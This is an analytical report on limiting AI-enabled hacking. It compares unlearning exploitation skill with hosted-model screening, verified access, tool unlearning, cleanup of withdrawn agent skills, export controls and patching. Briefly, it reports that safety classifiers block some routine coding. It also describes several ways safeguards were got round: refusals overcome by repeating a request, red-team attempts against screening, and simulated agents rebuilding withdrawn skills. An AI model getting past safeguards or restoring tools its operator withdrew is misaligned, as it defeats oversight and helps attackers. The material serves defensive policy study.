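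Companies also choose what to disclose, and they have commercial reasons to be selective. Anthropic argues in its report that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence, and Amazon recommends its own security services. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, so outsiders can't check its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Both companies did report failures, including some that reflect badly on Claude. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Those companies sell the models, but their reports fit Amazon's account, which is based on the attacker's own files.

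## Dividing the hazard between model and tools

The 2025 espionage campaign needed both Claude and a collection of penetration-testing tools. Someone deciding whether to remove exploitation skill from a model might want to know how much of the danger comes from the model and how much from the tools. If neither can carry out the attack alone, the split depends on the rule chosen for dividing the credit.

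*The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a lamp. To shine, the lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is therefore 100% responsible for the light, and the causes add up to 500%.

Their other example is phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and an amino acid found in all human diets. Because everyone eats the amino acid, genes explain all the variation in who gets the disease. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the mutation and only some diets contain the amino acid, diet would explain all the variation, though the disease would be the same. Doctors on Earth treat the disease through diet, even though diet explains none of the variation here.

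Anyone can download Metasploit, so differences in what attackers achieve with it come mostly from the people and models running it. This largely reflects how widely the tools have spread, and it doesn't show that changing the model is the best way to prevent attacks.

### A rule for sharing the credit

Game theory has a standard rule for dividing a joint result. Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes each participant's share as the worth that participant is expected to add to a group that forms at random. This is the only rule that satisfies a few simple conditions, including that interchangeable participants get equal shares and that the shares add up to the total.

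The calculation starts with a number v for each combination of parts, which is what that combination achieves by itself. For Incalmo, the toolkit that carries out the steps a model chooses, v can be the fraction of the 40 test networks on which an attack succeeded:

v(nothing) = 0; v(model) = 3/40 = 0.075; v(tools) = 0; v(both) = 37/40 = 0.925

Here the model is Claude Sonnet 4 with an ordinary command line. The zero for the tools is an assumption, based on the failure of the model-free program Caldera on ten of the networks. How much each part adds depends on which comes first:

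| Order | Added by the model | Added by the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then toolkit | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| Toolkit first, then model | 0.925 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.425 |

The two averages add up to 0.925, so the model receives about 54% of the credit and the toolkit 46%.

These figures are very rough because Singer and colleagues never ran Incalmo's own toolkit without a language model, and Caldera is a different program. Incalmo's route search can recommend the next step of an attack, so a simple script that followed its recommendations might succeed on some networks. With only two parts, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between what they achieve alone. A script that succeeded on just four of the 40 networks would therefore give the toolkit a higher Shapley value than the model, 0.475 to 0.45.

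The value for the model is also questionable, because the command line came with standard security programs. A model that can't run anything can't attack a network. If v(model) is zero too, each part receives 0.4625, half the total. The split is also even if success on a network requires succeeding in all five trials. Sonnet 4 did that on 28 networks with the toolkit and on none without it, so each part receives 0.35. The rule always divides credit equally between two parts that are useless alone, so an even split is not evidence that the model and the toolkit do similar amounts of work.

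### More parts, different shares

The shares also depend on how many alternatives the calculation includes. In one of Shapley's examples, a left and a right glove are worth $1 as a pair and nothing separately. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right glove, each gets 50 cents. If eight people each own a left glove and one person owns a right glove, the owner of the right glove gets about 89 cents, and each of the others gets just over one cent.

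The Incalmo toolkit and the ten language models that Singer and colleagues tested with it form a similar market. Each model succeeded on 6 to 9 of 10 networks. If the models were perfect substitutes and were counted as ten separate participants, Incalmo would receive 91% (10/11) of the credit and each model less than 1%. Adding ten equally good toolkits would reduce Incalmo's share, but the number of models or toolkits counted would not change how any single attack works.

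When a system is divided into more parts, each part's share of the effect can still change with the task. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent's scaffold and calculated exact Shapley values. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and questions that required combining several facts, tool use accounted for 70% of the sum of the absolute values. Instructions to plan had a negative value because they lowered the score on average. On school mathematics problems, tool use accounted for about 55%, and prompts asking the model to check its own work, almost worthless on the first task, became the second most valuable part. A part's value on one kind of attack may be just as unreliable a guide to its value on another.

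### Credit for skills that unlearning leaves alone

Even a well-measured value for the model would be a poor predictor of the effect of unlearning. The 0.50 covers everything Sonnet 4 contributes, including reading English, writing the short programs that Incalmo runs, and realising that passwords from one machine may work on another. Ten models of very different strength performed almost equally well with the toolkit, so most of this value probably comes from general abilities they share, which unlearning exploitation skill is meant to preserve.

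Treating exploitation skill as a separate part makes this clearer. Suppose an unlearned Sonnet 4 with the toolkit succeeded on 30 of the 40 networks, an invented figure, since nobody has run this test. Suppose also that no attack succeeds without general ability, and that an unlearned model always fails without the toolkit. Averaging over the six orders in which the three parts can be added assigns about 0.45 to general ability, 0.41 to the toolkit and 0.07 to exploitation skill.

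A developer should not use the 0.07 either, because its average includes orders in which the skill arrives before the toolkit, and attackers already have public toolkits such as Metasploit. For those attackers, removing the skill would lower the number of networks from 37 to 30, a loss of 0.175. Incalmo's code is also public, so attackers who don't have it yet can get it.

### Two losses to compare

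A developer can learn more from two subtractions than from a division of credit:

loss without tools = intact model without tools − unlearned model without tools

loss with tools = intact model with tools − unlearned model with tools

The loss without tools shows whether the removal worked at all. The loss with tools shows how much of that effect an attacker with tools would still face. Chen and colleagues provide all four scores for questions about famous people, which makes it possible to compare the losses with the recovered share. These are the results for their smallest model:

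| Unlearning method | Loss without tools | Loss with tools | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 13.1 | 6.0 | 80% |
| Training to say it doesn't know | 14.8 | 7.1 | 78% |
| DPO | 6.6 | 7.5 | 68% |
| Gradient ascent | 11.9 | 13.5 | 53% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a relative of NPO that also rewards a substitute answer. Tools raised the unlearned model's score by 16.0 points and the intact model's by 16.9, so the removal lowered the score by about as many points with tools as without. DPO's recovered share of 68% overstates how much of the removal tools undid, because it counts all of the unlearned model's gain as recovery, including gains on facts that the intact model didn't know either.

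With gradient ascent, the loss was also slightly larger with tools than without. A general failure to use tools doesn't explain this, because on questions about related subjects both the gradient ascent and DPO models scored a little higher with tools than the intact model did. The differences of a point or two could be chance, but the gap between these methods and NPO is large enough to suggest that the removal method affects how well tools replace the lost knowledge.

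Dividing one loss by the other would be misleading on hard targets. Sonnet 4 succeeded on only three networks with the command line, so it could lose at most three to unlearning there, compared with up to 37 with Incalmo. A developer who tested only the command line would therefore see a small loss at most, and might mistake it for evidence that removal hardly matters on company networks.

### Known and new vulnerabilities

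Each loss should also be measured separately for known and new vulnerabilities. For a known vulnerability, a packaged exploit should keep the loss with tools small, but for a new one the model has to build most of the exploit itself. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic did not specifically train for cyber tasks, trails Mythos 5 mostly at building exploits, so a model without the skill would probably lose much more on new vulnerabilities.

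Known vulnerabilities with no packaged exploit fall between these cases. The patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, but someone still has to write the exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle to such work used to be a shortage of experts in analysing compiled programs. Anyone relying on a model that had unlearned exploitation would presumably face that shortage again.

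The overall loss then depends on how much weight each kind of flaw receives. Suppose that unlearning causes a loss of 5 percentage points on flaws with ready-made exploits and 40 points on the others. Mai and colleagues' packages covered about 5% of the serious flaws they counted, and weighting by that share gives an average loss of about 38 points. About nine tenths of the attack activity that Kenna Security recorded involved flaws with public exploit code, and weighting by that share gives an average loss of 8.5 points. The first average applies to an attacker who needs to get into one particular system, whatever it runs, and the second is closer to the bulk of everyday attacks.

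### The experiment that would measure the losses

The experiment needs an intact and an unlearned version of one strong model. Researchers would test each version with no tools, with a command line and web search, and with those plus an exploit framework. They would run each combination on both known and new vulnerabilities, making twelve conditions.

A model with no tools can't interact with a live target, so in that condition it would write a complete program and the researchers would run it once. Agents in the other two conditions would need the same ordinary software installed, so that the exploit framework was the only difference between them. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) similarly proposes installing the same programs for both sides when comparing a plain command line with a more structured interface, and repeating the comparison on a leading closed model and an open one of similar size.

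The researchers would have to plant the new vulnerabilities themselves, as DARPA did for its contest, because search would find anything already published. Some of the known vulnerabilities should have no packaged exploit. A third version of the model, made to unlearn a harmless subject to the same degree, would show whether any drop in performance came from general damage.

Testing all the combinations matters because parts can interfere with each other. In Liu's experiment, the small Llama model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five parts of the scaffold. The hundreds of packages in an exploit framework might similarly distract an unlearned model that can't tell them apart. A study that added tools one by one in a fixed order could miss this.

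Most of the methods already exist in the recent evaluation literature. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking challenges. The testers varied the agents' settings, including whether the agents had a command line or could run Python. Their statistical model accounted for repeated attempts at the same challenge, which provide less information than the same number of attempts at different challenges. They also checked whether the agents failed to call tools correctly. In an unlearned model, such failures would be an early sign of damage.

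Running enough attempts would be the main expense. Detecting a fall in success from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 independent attempts per condition for an 80% chance of noticing it. Detecting that one loss is 10 percentage points larger than another takes about 800 per condition, or 9,600 for the whole experiment. AISI estimates from advertised prices that the open model GLM-5.2 costs about $6 a task on hacking tasks it solves reliably, so the attempts would cost about $60,000. Harder tasks would cost more, and properly unlearning exploitation skill in a model of that size would add to the cost.

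The competing explanations predict different gaps between the intact and unlearned versions:

| If this is true | Known flaws, no tools | Known flaws, search | Known flaws, exploit framework | New flaws, any tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages replace the skill | Large gap | Moderate gap | Almost no gap | Large gap |
| Reading restores the skill | Large gap | Almost no gap | Almost no gap | Small gap |
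| General ability does most of the work | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap | Small gap |
| Removal damages tool use | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap | Large gap |

The results with TermiAgent and Incalmo favour the first row for known flaws. Models unlearned with RMU produce gibberish in response to texts on forgotten subjects, so the last row is a real possibility for some unlearning methods. A small gap everywhere could also mean that the unlearning failed, so researchers would have to check the unlearned model's knowledge separately.

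Evidence on whether reading restores the skill is harder to interpret. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko and Islam, 2026) reanalyses 180 runs of a hacking agent whose model and tools stayed the same while its written guidance varied across four lengths, from about 600 to 36,000 tokens. In other fields, written procedures raise agents' success rates by an average of 16 points. The hacking agent got almost no benefit, and the guidance made it worse on one type of challenge. An intact model may already know what the guidance contains, in which case an unlearned model would gain more from it. Or written procedures may be a poor substitute for practice. The search condition would separate these explanations, because only the first predicts that search would narrow the gap between the intact and unlearned models.

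### Attackers who use something else

Even a large loss with tools would not equal the reduction in hazard, because an attacker isn't obliged to use the unlearned model. What matters is the best option left:

reduction in hazard = success with the intact model and tools − success with the best remaining option

Suppose an attacker would succeed on 60% of targets with the intact model and tools, and on 30% with the unlearned model and the same tools. If the attacker could switch to an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) and succeed on 50%, removal lowers the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points, not 30.

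The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on these tasks in October 2026, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, but the gap was larger on simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models.

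A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. AISI met few refusals from the open models it tested, and it overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's by just repeating the request.

For flaws with packaged exploits, an attacker probably loses almost nothing by switching models. Small open models already broke into more than half of TermiAgent's single-machine targets. Removing exploitation skill should matter more when the attacker needs to write an exploit, but closed models may keep their lead there for only months. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at about $1,000 each. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview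 in April, which can do similar work. If one closed developer removes the skill, attackers may also turn to another closed model that still has it, so how long they are delayed depends on what the other developers do.

An attacker can also do without a model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, and half of the people had access to AI tools. Those with AI did not do significantly better, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges. For such people, removing exploitation skill from the models of 2025 would have changed little, because the models hardly helped them.

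Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI models in April 2026 made attack skills much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without expertise. A novice who loses access to such an agent can't get similar results with Metasploit, whereas a professional penetration tester can, at least for known vulnerabilities, and mainly loses time.

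## Controls that act on tools and on their use

A penetration tester who loses access to a model with exploitation skill can still run Metasploit, and so can a weaker model. Removing that skill from one model's weights does not change this, but the company that hosts a model can refuse requests, the operator of an agent can restrict its tools, governments can regulate the supply of tools, and the owners of the systems under attack can repair them.

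### Screening requests to a hosted model

Most people use the strongest models through a provider's servers. An agent's tool results pass through those servers too, because the model has to read them before choosing the next step. The provider can therefore recognise an attack in progress even if every exploit comes from a library on the user's computer.

Anthropic screens traffic to Claude Opus 5 in two stages. First, a probe checks the model's activations on all traffic for signs of harmful cyber use, which takes little extra compute because the model has already calculated the activations. Anything suspicious then goes to a classifier, a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated, with extra weight on long agent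 tasks.

Anthropic published the rules behind the screening for Claude Fable 5 and largely carried them over to Opus 5. They sort cyber requests into four categories. Anthropic prohibits ransomware, other malware and data theft outright. For ordinary users, it also blocks "high-risk dual use", which covers activities common to attackers and professional testers, such as penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing passwords and moving between machines. It allows some low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and intends to allow all benign ones, including debugging, patching and questions about historical vulnerabilities.

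These categories cover much more than exploit writing. The models in the Incalmo experiments did not need to understand exploits, but they requested moves from one machine to another, which is high-risk dual use. The FortiGate attacker's request for a plan to reach more machines in a victim's network is also high-risk dual use. Unlearning aimed at exploit code would not have removed either ability.

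Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs. It reasons that people who have the source code are usually its developers, while attackers more often have only the compiled program. This distinction doesn't work for open-source software, whose code attackers can also read. Opus 5 looks for flaws about as well as Mythos 5, so an attacker could use it on an open-source project, but would need another way to build the exploit. The blogger thezvi also observes that the rule favours companies that share only compiled programs.

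Anthropic's tests suggest that the screening is hard to get around. Anthropic used another model, with its own safeguards off, to try to make Opus 5 complete attack tasks, some involving known vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell, and this rarely succeeded. Three outside companies also tried. One completed a single task in about 100 hours, with an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to carry over to other tasks, and the other two completed none. Anthropic still doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

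When someone finds a way around the screening, Anthropic proposes to judge its seriousness partly by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing scanners, fuzzers and exploit frameworks. Its example is a model tricked into finding Log4Shell. That would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The same scale gives less weight to help that is useful only to novices. That may underrate a model that only directs ready-made tools, since a novice ran the FortiGate campaign.

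### What screening costs legitimate users

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that at launch the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Later in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

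Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On the programming benchmark FrontierBench, thezvi reports that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered fell from 42% to 5%. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its coding agent about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. All these figures count both justified and mistaken interventions, so none is a false-positive rate.

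The same announcement gives a more direct measure of how much safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened, an older model finished the task. Part of the gap of about five points is probably due to chance and to security tasks that Anthropic means to block. Even so, the gap suggests that screening can lower an agent's score by several points on a test of programming, the ability that unlearning is also supposed to spare.

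The burden may rise again as models improve. Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 in every cyber test Anthropic reported for it. Anthropic kept Opus 5's rules for the new model but temporarily widened the safety margin.

### Verified access for security professionals

Unlearning removes a skill for every user, including authorized testers, whereas a provider can lift its screening for chosen users. When Opus 5 came out, verified defenders could apply to have blocks removed for work such as vulnerability research, and companies could apply for permission to do penetration testing.

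Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced this arrangement in October with three levels of access for Opus 5.5 and other recent models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out what each level allows:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
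| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review that involves the US government | Up to 25 |

Some uses, including extortion and attacks that disable a service, remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. It also requires security measures such as multi-factor authentication, because anyone who stole an approved account would gain its permissions.

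The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms. Verification requires proof of such claims. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation has to show that it has been registered as a business for at least a year, has two testers with offensive security certificates and has recently done client work.

These requirements exclude some legitimate users. An independent researcher can't get permission to develop exploits, because only organisations can apply for that level. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but acknowledges that high demand can make the wait longer. Approved users may still find allowed work blocked. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces refusals for vetted defenders but still blocks malicious activity.

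### Making a model forget a tool

A developer could also try to make a model forget how to use particular tools. Cheng and Amiri (2025) introduced a method for this, ToolDelete, in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*. They had in mind tools that prove insecure or go out of date, such as a hospital's interface to patient records, rather than hacking tools.

ToolDelete needs two versions of the model, one from before its training with tools and one from after. The researchers put questions about the unwanted tools to the earlier version and record its answers. They then train the later version to give those answers instead of calling the tools, while it keeps practising with the tools it should remember. A final step adjusts the weights to protect general abilities:

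final weights = unlearned weights + α × (weights before tool training − random starting weights)

The difference in brackets represents everything the model learned before its tool training, and α sets how much of it the developer adds back. Cheng and Amiri report that ToolDelete removed randomly chosen tools, preserved the others and took 74.8% less time than retraining the model.

The ToolDelete paper argues that deleting a tool from the list in the model's prompt isn't enough, because the weights still hold the knowledge and the model may ignore the list. ToolDelete instead changes the weights, aiming for a model that knows no more about the tool than it did before tool training. But a capable model can often use an unfamiliar tool if the prompt explains it. Scaffolds routinely supply such explanations, so an attacker who connects Metasploit to an agent would normally give it the documentation.

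Metasploit's manual and many examples of its use are on the web, so the earlier version of the model was probably trained on them, and copying that version's answers would preserve what it learned. Cheng and Amiri recognise that a model may have some skill with tools before its tool training, and they allow a stricter target of no knowledge when a tool is malicious.

Whether documentation restores a model's ability to use a forgotten tool probably depends on the unlearning method. Models unlearned with NPO answered well from a passage in the prompt, while RMU models produced gibberish. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalise searches for a removed subject. This training targets the decision to use a tool, so a manual in the prompt might undo less of it, although some prompts did weaken its effect.

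### Withdrawing a skill from a deployed agent

The operator of an agent can take away its tools without changing the model. For example, a company might withdraw a script for testing servers from its security agent and remove it from the agent's list of skills, which are stored packages of instructions or code. Copies may survive in old files, records of past conversations or the agent's memory, and the agent may be able to rebuild the script from them.

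*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 88 attacks in which a withdrawn skill had left traces. An attack succeeded if the agent put the skill back into use, for instance by saving a new copy or registering it as a tool. Without any defence, all 88 succeeded.

The defence has two parts. The first searches six places, including files, memory, conversation records and tool descriptions, for remnants of a withdrawn skill, and deletes or disables what it finds. The second tracks material from the skill as the agent copies or summarises it. The agent may read this material, but the software checks any step that would make the skill permanent or usable again. With both parts, 10 of the 88 attacks (11.4%) succeeded, compared with 75% under an earlier set of fixed rules.

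The defence also hindered some legitimate work. The agent still completed all 64 ordinary tasks, but its pass rate on 128 harmless tasks that resembled the attacks fell from 84.4% to 74.2%. With a stricter version of the defence, it passed only 18.8% of those 128 tasks. A rival defence, Task Shield, stopped every attack, but the agent using it failed all 64 ordinary tasks.

These numbers come from a simulation that used dummy data and logged actions such as running code or contacting an outside service instead of carrying them out. Shan and colleagues built every attack case to contain a route from the remnants to the withdrawn skill, so the 100% shows that such routes can work but doesn't measure how often real agents have them. The skills were general ones, not hacking skills.

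The 11.4% also needs caution because the defence blocked a step in only about 13 of all 160 test cases and merely flagged one for review in about 73, yet 78 attacks failed. Deleting remnants may have stopped many of them, or the scoring may have counted flagged steps as failures. A live system would need a person or a rule to act on the flags, and Shan and colleagues warn that flags alone guarantee nothing.

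An agent with internet access could download offensive tools such as Metasploit again after they are removed from the company's computers, so the operator would also have to limit which sites the agent can reach and which programs it can install. Such limits can keep a company's own agent from misusing tools, whether by mistake or because an intruder has taken control of it, but they don't restrict an attacker who sets up an agent of their own.

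### Export controls and laws on supplying hacking tools

Governments can control the export of the tools themselves. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control, and each state applies the list through its own export laws. In December 2013 the members added tools for using "intrusion software", which they define as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and that also extracts or changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

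The controls apply to systems and software for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, but not to intrusion software itself. Otherwise, a traveller with an infected phone would be exporting a controlled item. The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which people use to analyse compiled programs. A general exemption covers software in the public domain, here meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. In 2017 the members also exempted technical information exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

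The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls exempt publicly available software, which includes Metasploit's free version and the code on Exploit-DB. The controls therefore mainly affect commercial products that suppliers sell to selected customers, such as the spyware platforms that governments buy. A model that had unlearned exploitation would mostly use the public tools to make up for the missing skill. China is not a member of the arrangement, so the controls don't bind it.

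On 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later found that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Such an order can shut down a hosted model at once, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

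Other laws punish people who supply tools for crime. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which came into force in 2008, makes it an offence to make or supply an "article" intending someone to use it for hacking or a related crime. It is also an offence to supply one believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one in order to commit such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, so the definition may well include a model's weights.

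The word "likely" worried security professionals, because criminals use Metasploit and its maintainers know it. Under official guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales should consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate use, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether its maker designed it purely for crime. In practice, this protects the public frameworks and limits the law to people who knowingly equip criminals. The law could apply to someone who sold a criminal group an agent prepared for break-ins.

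Defenders have good reasons to oppose tighter rules. A tester needs a working exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real, and Metasploit depends on volunteers who share code across borders. When the US government proposed its version of the Wassenaar controls in 2015, security companies objected that they might need licences to send a sample of an attack to a colleague abroad. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because complying was difficult. The US rule that took effect in 2022 allows most such exchanges without a licence. Criminals can also trade exploits privately, so a ban on publication would take more tools from defenders than from organised attackers.

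The argument that publishing exploits helps defenders is weaker when no patch exists yet. In Kenna Security's data, flaws whose exploits were published before a patch were attacked earlier, and owners patched them no sooner. Delaying publication until owners have had time to install a fix would keep most of the benefit to testers and reduce the advantage to attackers. Researchers and framework maintainers can do this voluntarily. A law setting the delay would need to account for flaws that attackers are already using, because early publication of those exploits can help defenders.

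### Patching the targets

The target's owner can make a packaged exploit useless by installing the patch. This works whether the attacker has an intact model, an unlearned one or none, because the flaw the exploit relies on is gone. The FortiGate attacker failed against patched systems, among others. Equifax could have had the same protection in 2017, when the patch for the flaw in its web servers came out in March and intruders began stealing data in May.

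Organisations can't install every patch at once, but packaged exploits help them decide which to install first. In the data that Jacobs and colleagues used in 2019, 2,212 of 25,159 vulnerabilities had exploit code on Exploit-DB, and attackers exploited about 365 of those within a year. Patching only that 9% would have fixed about 39% of all the vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit. It would probably have covered a larger share of attack activity, because most activity involves flaws with public code. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA adopted a similar approach, ordering federal civilian agencies to fix flaws known to be under attack, normally within two weeks for recent ones.

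Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. A model can now turn a published fix into an exploit before users receive the update, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The organisations in Kenna's data took weeks to patch. Many owners therefore have less time to act than they used to, and those who wait for a packaged exploit may be too late.

Many widely used open-source projects also have few people to write patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure such software. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises companies to stop relying on components that no one maintains, and to consider having a language model write replacements for the functions they use. Exploits packaged for the old components would then no longer work. The replacements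 could contain new flaws, but an attacker would have to find and exploit those without a package.

Patching does not protect against new vulnerabilities or against weak or stolen passwords, which were enough for the FortiGate campaign. Unlearned models would probably be weakest at exploiting new vulnerabilities, so patching and unlearning complement each other to some extent. Neither protects against password attacks, because trying passwords takes little skill and there is no software flaw to fix.

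### An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine

An attacker can download a model, run it privately and connect it to any tool. The provider then sees no traffic to screen, and months after a closed model's release, an open-weight one may be about as good at cyber tasks. The controls hold up very differently in this situation:

| Control | Who applies it | Effect on a private open-weight agent |
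|---|---|---|
| Screening and verified access | Company hosting the model | None |
| Unlearning a tool | Developer, before release | Documentation or retraining may undo it |
| Cleaning up withdrawn skills | Operator of the agent | None, because the attacker is the operator |
| Export controls on intrusion tools | Governments | None on public tools |
| Laws against supplying or obtaining tools for crime | Governments | Still apply, if the police can identify and reach the person |
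| Patching | Owner of the target | Unchanged |

Defences inside the target's network, such as the defending agents that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, also keep working because they respond to what the attacker does there.

Developers of open-weight models have to keep unwanted skills out of the weights before release, because they can't add screening to other people's computers later. Removal therefore matters more for these models than for hosted ones, whose providers can block requests and update the blocks. Removal is also easier to reverse in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological threats, makes retraining harder, but nobody has published a comparable test for exploitation skill.
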